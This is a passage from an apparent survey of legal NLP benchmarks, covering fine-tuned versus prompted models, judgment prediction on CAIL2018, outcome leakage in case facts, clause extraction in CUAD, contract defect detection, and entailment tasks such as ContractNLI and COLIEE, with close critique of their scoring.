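| GPT-4.5 | Prompted | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 59% |

Lawma 8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the fine-tuning added 28 points. The smallest Lawma model has 135 million parameters, about the size of the models in LexGLUE, yet it nearly matched the best commercial model. These results are a strong argument for fine-tuning when scholars have a fixed set of questions and many court opinions.

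Lawma's lead over the prompted models is weaker evidence about legal understanding. Lawma was trained on many thousands of examples of how the databases' coders applied their own rules, while the prompted models were given only a short description of each rule. On the ideological direction of the decision that the Supreme Court was reviewing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than always giving the same answer, and Lawma 8B beat it by 30 points. Some of that gap probably reflects familiarity with the coders' conventions. This is consistent with a further experiment in which a Llama model trained only on the appeals court tasks reached 51.6% on the Supreme Court tasks, compared with 82.4% for Lawma 8B, which was trained on both.

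To find out how many examples a scholar would need, the team fine-tuned separate models for ten tasks. A few hundred labelled cases were enough to match or beat Claude on seven of them. To save money, the team had tested Claude on only 100 items per task, so its scores could easily be off by eight points either way. The commercial models all date from early 2025 or before, so Lawma 8B's nine-point lead doesn't show how it compares with current ones.

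The appeals court database records how often two human coders agreed. On the general issue of a case they agreed 97.6% of the time, and Lawma 8B matched the database's label 93.2% of the time, after an adjustment that undoes the removal of common labels. On ideological direction the figures were 94% and 80.5%. Agreement rates are a useful guide to how noisy the labels are, but a model can exceed them, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call them a natural upper bound. On a task about the weight of the evidence, Lawma 8B scored 78.7%, while the coders agreed 76% of the time. If two coders each answered a yes/no question correctly 86% of the time and erred independently, they would agree on 76% of cases (0.86² + 0.14²), but a perfect model would agree with either of them on 86%.

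### Predicting a judgment

In legal judgment prediction, a model receives the facts of a case and predicts the court's decision. In the widely used Chinese dataset CAIL2018, the decision consists of the applicable article of the criminal law, the charge and the prison term. Wu and colleagues used a version with 164 articles, 42 charges and 10 intervals of prison time.

In one case, the defendant rented cars and then sold them. Two fine-tuned models predicted contract fraud, perhaps because the word "contract" appeared in the facts. The correct charge was plain fraud, since the contract was only a means of getting the cars.

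Hou and colleagues distinguish judgment prediction from ordinary text classification by the links between its three labels. The article of law helps determine the charge, and both help determine the sentence. Wu and colleagues built these links into their system. A small fine-tuned model first proposes a few candidate labels, and a search tool finds a similar earlier case for each. A larger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then compares the cases and selects a label. It receives the predicted article when selecting the charge, and both the article and the charge when selecting the sentence. Withholding these earlier predictions reduced accuracy from 95.0% to 87.4% on charges and from 48.7% to 38.1% on sentences.

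The full system was right on 87.07% of statutes, 94.99% of charges and 48.72% of sentences. A lawyer would want to know how often all three were right for the same case, but these figures only give a range. If no case contained more than one error, the share of cases with an error would be the sum of the error rates (12.93%, 5.01% and 51.28%), which is 69.22%, and all three labels would be right in about 31% of cases. If the statute and charge errors all fell in cases where the sentence was also wrong, all three would be right in 48.72%. The true share is therefore between 31% and 49%, and probably closer to the top, because a wrong statute makes a wrong charge or sentence more likely.

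Although the system scored 87% for statutes, its macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, was only 56.6%, so it must have done badly on many of the rarer articles.

Criminal sentences are hard to predict partly because of how benchmarks score them. If one interval ended at 36 months, a prediction of 37 months for a 36-month sentence would be counted as wrong, just like a prediction of ten years. *JPO* treats exact matching as too strict for this reason and bases credit on the relative error. *VERDICT* (2026), which uses a team of AI agents to predict judgments, keeps the ten intervals but also reports whether the right one was among the model's top two guesses.

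Prompted models have improved greatly since gpt-3.5-turbo found 4% of the statutes. *LegalEvolver* (2026) compares several of them with older fine-tuned models on CAIL2018. Qwen-Max, a large commercial model from China, got 78.8% of statutes, 76.4% of charges and 10.5% of sentences right. BERT, a small fine-tuned model of the LexGLUE generation, got 80.6%, 76.4% and 19.2%. On a second dataset, Qwen-Max was slightly ahead on statutes and four points ahead on charges, but again far behind on sentences. A model can know the law without knowing how harshly courts usually punish a given crime, which BERT could learn from its training cases.

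These figures are not comparable with the 2023 ones. BERT's accuracy in predicting criminal sentences was 40.0% in Wu and colleagues' tests and 19.2% in *LegalEvolver*. Both teams call the dataset CAIL2018, but they must have prepared the data or defined the labels differently.

### Facts written after the decision

A more basic objection to judgment prediction is that the "facts" usually come from the published judgment, which the court wrote after it had decided the case. Judges tend to select and describe facts in a way that supports their conclusion, and sometimes they reveal the outcome directly. A model might therefore be recognising a decision instead of predicting one. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) reports that only 12 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions actually predicted them.

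Watson and colleagues tested how well models could predict whether each claim in an employment tribunal case won, lost or ended in some other way. The models worked from short case summaries written by another language model, which had been told to leave out the outcome. Experts still found clues to the outcome in 26% of the test claims, and most of the models did better on those claims than on the rest.

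The team then examined the 5,000 three-word phrases that its best simple model relied on. A language model picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier given only these 200 phrases reached a macro-F1 of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for the full model. Two law PhD students given the same summaries scored about 51. This suggests that a model can outscore people with legal training at "prediction" by using little more than phrases that reveal the result.

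In the same experiments, the team removed the 200 phrases and trained the model again, and its score fell only to 61.6. Watson and colleagues conclude that useful information remains once the obvious clues are gone, and that researchers can keep using published judgments if they check them for leaks.

The list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor who checked 30 phrases agreed with the language model's verdict on only 53% of them. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", is the start of the name of a common wage claim, which a worker would use long before any hearing. The classifier restricted to 200 phrases may therefore get part of its score from legitimate information. The retrained model may still benefit from subtler clues, because removing a few phrases leaves in place the judge's choice of which facts to mention.

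A better test uses documents from before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite work by Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) on the European Court of Human Rights, in which accuracy dropped when the models used such documents. Part of the drop may have occurred because early documents lack some of the information the court later considered. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) used only filings made before the outcome in US state and federal cases, and included settlement as a possible outcome alongside winning and losing. Its forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. For about 5% of documents, the model predicted a win or a loss with high enough confidence that such predictions were right at least 95% of the time.

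Forecasting court outcomes is possible, but a typical forecast is only modestly better than a simple baseline. CAIL2018 tests the easier task of choosing labels that fit facts a court has already settled. A high score there is relevant to someone who wants to check charges against established facts or sort old judgments. A client who asks a lawyer about their chances before anyone has established the facts needs evidence from forecasting tests instead.

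## Extraction of names, dates and clauses

In an extraction task, the model has to find specific text in a document, such as a judge's name, the date a contract ends or a clause on page 70. The answer is usually a span, which is a continuous stretch of the document. This differs from a classification task, where the model is given the text it has to label.

### What an extraction task has to specify

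Benchmark builders first have to define the types of thing to look for. In named-entity recognition, a model finds names and similar expressions and gives each a type. *Named Entity Recognition in Indian court judgments* (Kalamkar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) uses 14 types, some with definitions that aren't obvious from their names. In the opening part of a judgment, "court" means only the court that decided the case, but in the main text it means any court. An earlier case counts as a "precedent" if the judgment names the parties, and as a "case number" if it gives only the number.

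Benchmark builders also need a rule for where a span begins and ends. Kalamkar and colleagues mark "Bank of China" as one organisation and do not also mark "China" as a place. When the relevant words in a contract are in two separate passages, the contract dataset CUAD joins the passages with a marker for the omitted text, according to *MExAS* (2026), which reuses CUAD to test search by AI agents.

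A document may not contain the answer. Many contracts have no non-compete clause, for example, and a model that always returns something will invent one or quote an unrelated passage. A good benchmark therefore includes questions with no answer and instructions for replying to them.

Finally, the builders must decide whether the model must copy its answer word for word from the document. Suppose a contract says that payment is due "thirty days after the Effective Date" and the effective date is 1 March 2026. The quoted words are the answer if the model must copy, but "31 March 2026" is also right if rephrasing is allowed. The calculated date is perhaps more useful, though it is harder to score and to trace back to the contract. Summarisation, which some surveys count as extraction, usually involves rephrasing.

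### Names in judgments and complaints

InLegalNER, a dataset by Kalamkar and colleagues, has 46,545 labelled entities. Their best model reached an F1 of 91.1 under strict scoring, which requires both the boundaries and the type of an entity to be correct. It reached 94.9 under lenient scoring, which requires the correct type but accepts any overlap with the labelled entity.

| Type | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
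|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 80.1 | 96.2 |
| Date | 91.9 | 98.7 |
| Witness | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The gap is largest for precedents, whose names average 62 characters. In one example, the gold answer was "Mr Amit Kumar Vs State of Maharashtra" and the model left out "Mr". Strict scoring counts this as an error, though it would not matter to a lawyer looking for the case. Witness scores are the same under both rules, so the errors there are real, such as a missed witness or a wrong type.

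The way the team built the dataset may have raised these scores. A program suggested labels, and law students and data scientists corrected them. From the second of four rounds onwards, the suggestions came from an earlier version of the model design that later scored best. People tend to accept plausible suggestions, so the corrected labels may be biased towards that design, although the team reviewed the test data twice. The team also favoured sentences with many entities. A full judgment has long passages without any, which give a model more chances to mark entities that aren't there.

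Lawyers often need to know someone's role in a case as well as their name. Three LegalBench tasks from Guha and colleagues use excerpts from complaints in securities class actions, in which investors sue together. The model has to list the plaintiffs in one task, the individual defendants in another and the company defendants in the third. Suppose a pension fund sues Northgate Corp. and its chief executive, and the complaint also mentions Northgate's bank. A model could correctly recognise the fund, Northgate and the bank as organisations, but only Northgate is a company defendant. InLegalNER also has entity types for the parties, but about 85% of the petitioners in its training data come from the opening part of a judgment, where the layout helps to identify them.

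### Scoring a span that is partly right

Take an invented contract with this ten-word gold span:

> Either party may terminate on sixty days' prior written notice

A model returns only the last six words, "on sixty days' prior written notice". Its score depends on the measure.

| Measure | Calculation | Score | When it suits a lawyer's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Are the spans identical? | 0 | A date, name or amount goes straight into a database or calendar |
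| Precision | 6 / 6 | 1 | Irrelevant text would waste reading time |
| Recall | 6 / 10 | 0.6 | A missing condition or exception could be costly |
| F1 | 2 × 1 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) | 0.75 | Both kinds of error matter about equally |
| Overlap | 6 / 10 | 0.6 | The extract only has to lead the lawyer to the right place |

Overlap, also called the Jaccard coefficient, is the number of words in both the predicted and gold spans divided by the number of words in either. If the gold span has ten words and the model returns only six of them, overlap and recall are both 0.6 because the prediction lies inside the gold span. If the model also returns ten irrelevant words, recall is still 0.6, but overlap falls to 6 / 20, or 0.3.

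The six words omit who can terminate, so they are enough for a lawyer who will read the whole clause in the contract but not for one who relies on a table of extracts. None of these measures accounts for how much each word matters. A model that copies a long cap on liability but leaves out "except for fraud" will score well on all of them except exact match.

### Finding clauses in whole contracts

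*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) requires the model to search a whole contract, whereas LegalBench's yes/no tasks from CUAD give it one clause at a time. CUAD contains 510 contracts of 25 types that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They range from a few pages to more than a hundred.

The contracts have 13,101 labelled clauses in 41 categories. Some categories cover general information, such as the parties, dates and governing law. Others cover restrictions on how a company can run its business, or terms that could cost it money. On average, the clauses in one category make up about 0.25% of a contract.

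Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training labelled the contracts according to more than 100 pages of rules. Three more annotators verified each label, and experienced lawyers checked the quality. The labels are still not fully consistent. Chalkidis and colleagues considered CUAD for LexGLUE but left it out, partly because the gold answers for "parties" are sometimes a company's name and sometimes a long phrase, and partly because all models scored very low.

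For each category, the model receives a short question and marks the start and end of every relevant span. A prediction counts as correct if its overlap with a gold span is at least 0.5, so the six-word answer above would pass. The model also gives each prediction a confidence score. If researchers accept less confident predictions, recall rises and precision usually falls. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore report precision at a fixed recall of 80% or 90%, and the area under the whole precision-recall curve.

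At 80% recall, precision was 8.2% for BERT-base, a model from 2018, and 44.0% for DeBERTa-xlarge, the best model at this level. A lawyer would have to read about 11 irrelevant passages for each relevant one with BERT, and between one and two with DeBERTa. Finding more of the clauses required much more reading, because at 90% recall DeBERTa's precision fell to 17.8%, or nearly five irrelevant passages for each relevant one.

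The 0.5 overlap threshold is reasonable for long clauses but risky for short answers. *MExAS* removed 2,706 CUAD "clauses" of fewer than eight words, mostly names, dates and titles. If a contract takes effect on "April 1, 2020" and expires on "April 1, 2021", the two dates share two of their four distinct words, so their overlap is exactly 0.5. A model that gave the expiry date as the effective date would be marked correct. Exact match would be a better rule for dates.

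### When the clause is not there

CUAD's test set has 102 contracts and 4,182 questions, of which 2,938 (70%) have no answer. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tested an older fine-tuned model on this test set, with thresholds chosen to reach 90% recall where possible. The model found 82% of the gold spans but also returned text for 45% of the questions with no answer. Almost two thirds of its output was in response to these questions.

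The model's precision was 8.2% by CUAD's method, although 20.3% of the strings it returned matched an annotated clause. The figures differ because CUAD counts overlapping strings that match the same clause as one success, but counts each string that matches no clause as a separate error. A developer could therefore change the score by merging overlapping strings, without finding any more clauses.

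Newer models can read a whole contract at once, but they also return text when the contract contains no relevant clause. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on CUAD, with instructions to answer "no related clause" where appropriate. An answer had to contain the whole gold span to count as correct. A model could satisfy this strict rule by copying a whole page, so the paper also reported how much each answer overlapped with the gold span.

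| Model | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Gemini rarely marked an existing clause as missing (1%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.1). Its problem was returning text for clauses that were absent. The paper also reports F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, and precision and recall can be calculated from the two scores. If the scores pool all the questions, Gemini returned text for about half of the absent clauses and GPT-4.1 for about a fifth. A lawyer checking that a contract has no exclusivity clause would therefore find GPT-4.1 more useful, although both models date from 2025 and have since been superseded.

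### Events and arguments

Some extraction tasks identify what happened in a case. In event detection, the model finds the word or phrase that signals an event (the trigger) and assigns the event a type. *LEVEN* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) contains 150,977 labelled events from 8,116 Chinese criminal cases. In one example, Alice hits a pedestrian with her car, leaves him under a bridge and drives off, and he dies. The triggers are "crashed into" (traffic accident), "dumped" (desertion), "drove off" (escape) and "died" (death). Under Chinese law, the desertion and the death turn a traffic offence into intentional homicide.

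Of the 108 event types, 64 relate to criminal charges and 44 are general, such as selling or employing. The general types matter because an ordinary act can change the charge, as driving away does here. A BERT model scored 84 on micro-F1 and 77 on macro-F1, which means it did worse on rare event types. The task only requires a model to identify triggers and their event types, so a model can get a perfect score without identifying who abandoned whom.

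Detecting events can also help with other tasks. When Yao and colleagues gave models the detected events, precision in predicting judgments from little training data rose by 2.2 points on average. In case retrieval, a standard measure of ranking quality rose by 1.5 points. These gains are small, but they are evidence that the events contain information the models had not picked up from the text.

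Argument extraction is harder because the model must also work out how passages support each other. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), two law students annotated 42 tax opinions. They labelled spans as rule, analysis, conclusion, background facts or procedural history. They then linked the rules and analysis to the conclusions these supported, and could add a step the judge had left unstated.

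Both students annotated ten of the opinions independently. Their agreement on the labels ranged from 0.45 for procedural history to 0.88 for background facts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much less on the links. When the team paired the students' spans one to one and scored the links the same way as F1, agreement was at most 0.16. With looser pairing, it rose to 0.39 for direct links and about 0.64 for whether one passage supported another through any chain of steps.

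Agreement on unstated steps was even weaker than the headline figure implies. In one comparison of 64 places where a student could have added a step, both students added one at 2, only one did at 21, and neither did at 41. They therefore agreed at 67% of the places, but almost always that no step was needed. A law professor chose the better version of each opinion as the gold answer. Because trained readers agreed so little, a model that draws different links from the gold answer may have read the opinion in another defensible way.

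### Finding defects in contracts

Lawyers who review contracts also look for mistakes, and two recent benchmarks test whether models can do the same. The first comes from *Better Call CLAUSE* (Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant defects in contracts from CUAD and a second dataset. The five kinds of defect are ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency. Each comes in two versions, one that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law. This produced about 7,500 altered contracts with 23,955 defects.

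A Gemini model filtered out weak defects, and three researchers in language processing approved 98.6% of a sample. A legal expert had confirmed that the categories were realistic, but no lawyer checked the individual defects.

In the first test, models had to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall above 90%, a precision of about 49% and an accuracy of about 48%. These figures imply that it also flagged around 95% of the unaltered contracts. Always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of about 66%, slightly better than Gemini's 63 to 65%. GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time, less often than random guessing, which would be right about half the time.

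These poor results may partly reflect a flaw in the test, which treats the original contracts as free of defects. Real contracts often contain mistakes, and the test would mark a model wrong for flagging one in an original.

In a harder test, the models had to find each defect, explain it and, where relevant, cite the law it violated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cited a matching law less than 14% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations and gave them about 4 out of 5 for clarity but no more than 2.6 for completeness. A clear explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has understood the defect. The citation scores are harder to interpret because a model also produced the citations in the answer key, and another law might sometimes have been an equally good answer.

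The second benchmark, *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026), relies on lawyers instead. It tests "scrubbing", the final check for drafting errors before the parties sign. According to Chen and colleagues, whose company, Thomson Reuters, created the benchmark, nine lawyers with at least eight years in practice annotated 44 CUAD contracts from scratch. They recorded the existing errors and added more to balance the categories. CLAUSE also draws on CUAD, so the existing errors support the suspicion that its original contracts already contained errors.

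The benchmark has 3,014 items in nine categories. In one category, which has about half the items, the model lists the contract's defined terms. The other eight are types of error, such as capitalised terms that the contract never defines (689 items) and references to the wrong party (130). The model must report each error and its location, for instance that a cross-reference in section 7(a)(i) cites section 9.1 instead of 10.1.

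The main score is recall, averaged over the nine categories, because a missed error costs a lawyer more than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues tested several models on both ContractScrub and LegalBench:

| Model | ContractScrub | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.7 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 84.3 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 56.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.1 | 81.4 |
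| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 | 80.7 |

The LegalBench scores are within 4 points of each other, while the ContractScrub scores differ by up to 29. Someone choosing a model to check contracts would learn little from the LegalBench column. Small differences on ContractScrub call for caution because five of its nine categories average only about 75 items each but together determine more than half of the score.

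Other reports of the results differ. Bang and colleagues write that only one model reached a recall of 0.75, while the conference abstract of *ContractScrub* reports only one model with a recall above 0.60. The versions may have used different models or settings. In all versions, almost every model missed more than a quarter of the items.

Named-entity recognition does not test this kind of checking, because a reader can usually recognise a name from the sentence around it. Kalamkar and colleagues' annotators labelled the main text of judgments one sentence at a time and could consult the full judgment if needed. A model could correctly label "section 9.1" as a provision without detecting that the contract should have cited section 10.1. To find that error, it has to read both sections and work out which one the drafter meant. It has to search the whole contract to confirm that a term is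 undefined.

A model that is good at finding planted defects may not be good at reviewing contracts. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes an open model for Japanese law trained partly on clauses with planted one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party. Learning to spot these terms did not help the model with review checklists based on expert commentary. The checklists emphasise consequences for start-ups, such as the effect of a clause on a later sale of the company. Claude Opus covered 47.5% of the checklist points, and the open models covered 17% to 27%.

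## Entailment between a legal text and a claim

A text entails a claim if the text makes the claim true. In an entailment task, the model receives a legal text and a claim and must decide whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, the text might be a confidentiality agreement, and the claim might be that the recipient may copy the other side's documents.

Lawyers need the third answer because their advice depends on whether an agreement forbids something or doesn't mention it. If the agreement forbids copying, a client who makes copies is in breach, and a lawyer who wants copying allowed has to get the ban removed. If the agreement doesn't mention copying, the general law determines whether the client may copy, and the lawyer may only need to add a sentence. A model that answers "no" in both cases doesn't show the lawyer which one applies.

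### One clause, three labels

Suppose clause 3 of an invented agreement reads:

> Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to any person, except to employees who need it to evaluate the Transaction.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient may share some Confidential Information with some employees | Entailed | The exception allows it |
| Recipient may share some Confidential Information with outside advisers | Contradicted | The ban covers any person, and the exception covers only employees |
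| Recipient may copy some Confidential Information | Not mentioned | The clause only deals with disclosure |

Suppose that clause 14, several pages later, reads: "Despite clause 3, Recipient may also disclose Confidential Information to its lawyers and accountants." The contract now entails the claim about advisers, although clause 3 hasn't changed. A benchmark must supply the whole contract to test whether a model takes clause 14 into account.

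A model can also get the label right for the wrong reason. Suppose clause 9 requires Recipient to train its employees in data security, and the model cites this clause as evidence that Recipient may share information with employees. "Entailed" is the right label, but clause 9 doesn't permit disclosure. In a contract that had the training clause but no exception for employees, the same reasoning would produce the wrong label.

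### ContractNLI

*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests entailment using 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which a party promises to keep information secret. "NLI" stands for natural language inference, which is what computer scientists call the entailment task. The agreements came from Google searches in seven countries and from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Lawyers look for the same points in every agreement of this type, so the benchmark pairs every contract with the same 17 claims. Examples are that the receiving party may share information with employees, may make copies, and must return or destroy information when the agreement ends. Many of the claims contain the word "some", so a single narrow permission is enough to make such a claim true.

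For each claim, the model chooses one of the three labels. If it chooses "entailed" or "contradicted", it must also mark whole sentences or list items as evidence. An average contract has 78 of these. The evidence must make sense on its own, so it may include the opening words of a list as well as the relevant item, even if they are pages apart.

A researcher in computational linguistics labelled the contracts with help from two workers hired through an online marketplace. Paralegals had reviewed the claims. The test split has 123 contracts and 2,091 labels. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count 968 entailments, 903 claims not mentioned and 220 contradictions among these labels.

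The models of 2021 handled the rare label badly:

| System | Accuracy | F1 on contradictions | F1 on entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each claim | 67.4% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Simple classifier using word frequencies | 73.3% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| BERT-large, adapted by Koreeda and Manning | 87.5% | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, first trained on CUAD | 89.2% | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Koreeda and Manning's adaptation put a marker before each sentence or list item, and the model classified the text after each marker as evidence or not. BERT could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so they also cut each contract into overlapping windows and gave more weight to the verdicts from windows that seemed to contain evidence. In their trials with BERT-large, versions with this weighting averaged 80% accuracy and versions without it averaged 45%, probably because most windows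 are irrelevant to a given claim.

Finding the evidence went better than spotting contradictions. At 80% recall, BERT-large's evidence had a precision of 79%.

Contradictions remain hard for open models. *Breaking Bureaucracy*, a 2026 evaluation of open models for legal document review, reports contradiction F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.44 for ten recent models. Each score is an average over the claims. Contracts rarely or never contradict some of these claims, so the average depends on how the scoring program treats a claim with no contradictions. The best model's F1 of 0.44 is higher than the harmonic mean of its reported precision and recall, 0.36. That can't happen if all three figures are averages over the same claims, so the scoring program probably left some claims out of the F1 average. Contradiction scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

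### Exceptions and definitions

Koreeda and Manning suspected that exceptions caused much of the difficulty. In 12% of the contract–claim pairs in their development split, an exception in the same sentence reversed a general rule, as in clause 3 above. In 7% the exception was somewhere else, as in clause 14, but 44% of the contracts had at least one distant exception that affected a claim.

They then checked how often their best model was right when the correct answer was the rarer of "entailed" and "contradicted". An exception in the same sentence reduced its accuracy from 77% to 40%, and a distant exception reduced it from 72% to zero. The zero is based on four or five cases at most. The development split has 1,037 pairs from 61 contracts, about 73 of those pairs (7%) have a distant exception, and the rarer label was correct in only 6% of the 73.

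Definitions can also change an answer. A contract might allow disclosure only to "Representatives" and define them elsewhere as employees and professional advisers. Koreeda and Manning found such cases no harder than others. But the correct answer in every such case was the more common label, so a model could have got it right without reading the definition.

In another experiment, the models received the correct evidence and had to decide only whether it entailed or contradicted the claim. F1 on contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.66 for the smaller BERT model and to 0.62 for the larger one. The models had therefore missed some contradictions because they had not found the right passage, but they still made errors when given it.

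None of the three labels fits a contract that supports a claim in one clause and contradicts it in another, if nothing settles which clause prevails. Choudhury and colleagues inserted such conflicts into the contracts for CLAUSE. Their reviewers saw the two clauses together, whereas a model reading the whole contract has to find them.

### What LegalBench's version leaves out

Guha and colleagues turned 14 of ContractNLI's 17 claims into separate yes/no tasks for LegalBench, so that models that can only take short inputs could attempt them. Each item pairs a contract excerpt with a question about whether the excerpt supports the claim. The "yes" items use passages that ContractNLI's annotators had marked as evidence, while the "no" items are a mix of passages that contradict the claim and random passages about other claims.

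This removed the distinction between "contradicted" and "not mentioned". It also made many "no" items easy, because a model can reject a random passage about returning documents simply because it isn't about employees. The model is given the excerpt, so it no longer has to search a contract or cite evidence, and it can't find a clause outside the excerpt that reverses the answer.

Some excerpts don't clearly support their gold answer. One claim is that the receiving party may acquire similar information from a third party. The gold answer for its sample item is "yes", but the excerpt only defines confidential information as excluding information that becomes public. It doesn't mention acquiring information from a third party.

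*CEBench* (2024), a toolkit for comparing models by cost, restores some of the text around each excerpt. In one of its examples, the annotated passage starts mid-sentence, with "was independently developed by the Recipient", so a reader needs the preceding words to know what was developed and why it matters. A high score on LegalBench's version shows that a model can recognise a supporting passage when given one, which is only part of reviewing a contract.

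### Checking the evidence

In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models for a label and exact quotations from the contract, then compared the quotations with ContractNLI's gold evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 80.8% of the labels right and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 74.7%, but both had an F1 of 0.49 on evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got fewer labels right than GPT-5.2 but scored higher on evidence.

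A model can have an evidence F1 of 0.49 without citing any wrong sentences, because ContractNLI's annotators marked every relevant sentence, even when one would have been enough. If a model cites one of three sufficient sentences, its precision is 100%, its recall is 33% and its F1 is 0.5, although that one sentence might satisfy a lawyer.

To build its training data, the team generated answers with two open models and kept those with the right label. Before any filtering for quotation quality, 17% of these answers for entailed and contradicted claims cited no correct sentence. When the answers did cite something, about 90% of the cited sentences were in the gold evidence, but they made up only a little over half of it.

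Nayakanti and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on the labels alone, without evidence. Its accuracy rose to 89.6% and its evidence F1 to 0.56. They suggest that the model could already find evidence but often gave none because it answered "not mentioned". The share of its quotations that appeared word for word in the contract rose from 60% to 73%, so a lawyer's search for the exact words would still fail for more than a quarter of them.

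None of these checks work for "not mentioned", because no sentence proves that a contract omits something. A lawyer has to read the whole contract to confirm that answer.

### Case law and statutes at COLIEE

COLIEE, an annual competition on legal information extraction and entailment, has tasks on Canadian case law and Japanese statutes. Some of these tasks test retrieval. In the case-law entailment task, a model receives a fragment of a court's decision and an earlier case, and must pick the paragraphs in the earlier case that entail the fragment. Many paragraphs in that case may discuss the same legal concept without supporting the decision.

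The scores in 2026 were low. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, IAI, reached an F1 of 0.49, with 45% precision and 54% recall. A run by Ngo, Le and colleagues had the highest precision, 76%, but found only 25% of the correct paragraphs.

A change in the number of correct answers explains part of this. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) tuned their system on cases averaging 1.22 correct paragraphs and told the model to select at most one. The 100 test cases had 294 correct paragraphs in total, so even if all 100 selections had been right, recall would have been only 34% and F1 0.51.

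After the competition, the team let the model select several paragraphs. With the same model and worked examples, F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.55, higher than the winner's score. The comparison with the winner is not fair, because the other teams had no chance to adjust their systems after seeing the answers. Still, the increase shows that a low score on this task can come from a wrong guess about how many paragraphs to return rather than a failure to understand them.

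The statute task is closer to pure entailment. The model receives one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and a statement from the bar exam, and answers whether the statement follows from the articles. Alshehri and colleagues won in 2026 with 79 of 82 correct (96.3%), one more than the next team. Their system combined the votes of several open models. On 258 older questions, it scored 93.0%, while the best of those models alone scored 84.9%.

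Two of the three errors involved an exception introduced by the Japanese for "provided that", which most of the models misread as cancelling the main rule. The third involved the difference between "all" and "any", and all nine models in the basic ensemble got it wrong. A lawyer would consider these distinctions basic. They resemble the exceptions that were difficult for models in ContractNLI.

The prompt also made a large difference. Ngo and colleagues scored 87.8% with solved examples in the prompt, but 50.0% with the same model when the prompt had strict instructions for step-by-step deduction and no examples. About half of the statements are true, so always answering "no" would also score around 50%. The strict prompt had produced scores between 78% and 90% on questions from earlier years, and the team thinks it made the model reject statements too readily.

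Another task requires both an answer and the articles that support it. The most accurate run, from Ngo and colleagues, got 78 of 82 answers right but had an F2, the recall-weighted version of F1, of 0.22 on the articles. Since its recall was perfect, its precision, the share of cited articles that were relevant, must have been about 5%. Another team's run got 74 answers right with an F2 of 0.78, which implies a precision of about 40%. A lawyer who wanted to check the answers might well prefer the second system.

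### Privacy policies

Entailment also suits privacy policies, because users want to know whether a policy allows a certain practice. Here too, a promise not to sell data is very different from a policy that doesn't mention selling it. LegalBench has one such task, in which the model reads a clause from an app's privacy policy and decides whether a description of the clause is correct.

*PolicyLR* (2024) describes a test on whole policies, using judgments from ToS;DR, a project whose moderators check claims about websites' terms and policies. A search tool picked the 5 or 10 most relevant segments of the policy, and a language model then decided whether they supported the claim. In the error analysis, the model was wrong on 204 of the 1,300 claims that the policies supported (16%) and 76 of the 1,222 that they did not support (6%).

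The paper separates two causes of error. If the search tool did not pick the passage the moderators had relied on, the model lacked the context it needed. If the tool did pick the passage and the model still answered incorrectly, the error was in its reasoning. This distinction is useful for improving a system, but it only works for supported claims, since the moderators had no passage to save for the others.

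### Legal inference or surface cues

A model can do fairly well on ContractNLI without using the contract text. The 17 claims never change, so it can learn the usual answer to each one. Nayakanti and colleagues found that a lookup table of these answers gets 65.9% of the test labels right. In the original experiments, Koreeda and Manning replaced each claim with its own meaningless symbol, and BERT-large's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. The model had learned from the training contracts what to look for under each symbol, so it hardly needed the wording of the claims.

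Prompted models don't have this advantage, because nobody has shown them how often each claim is true. GPT-5.2's 80.8% is therefore better evidence of inference than its 15-point lead over the lookup table suggests. However, the test set has been public since 2021, so the model may have seen it in training.

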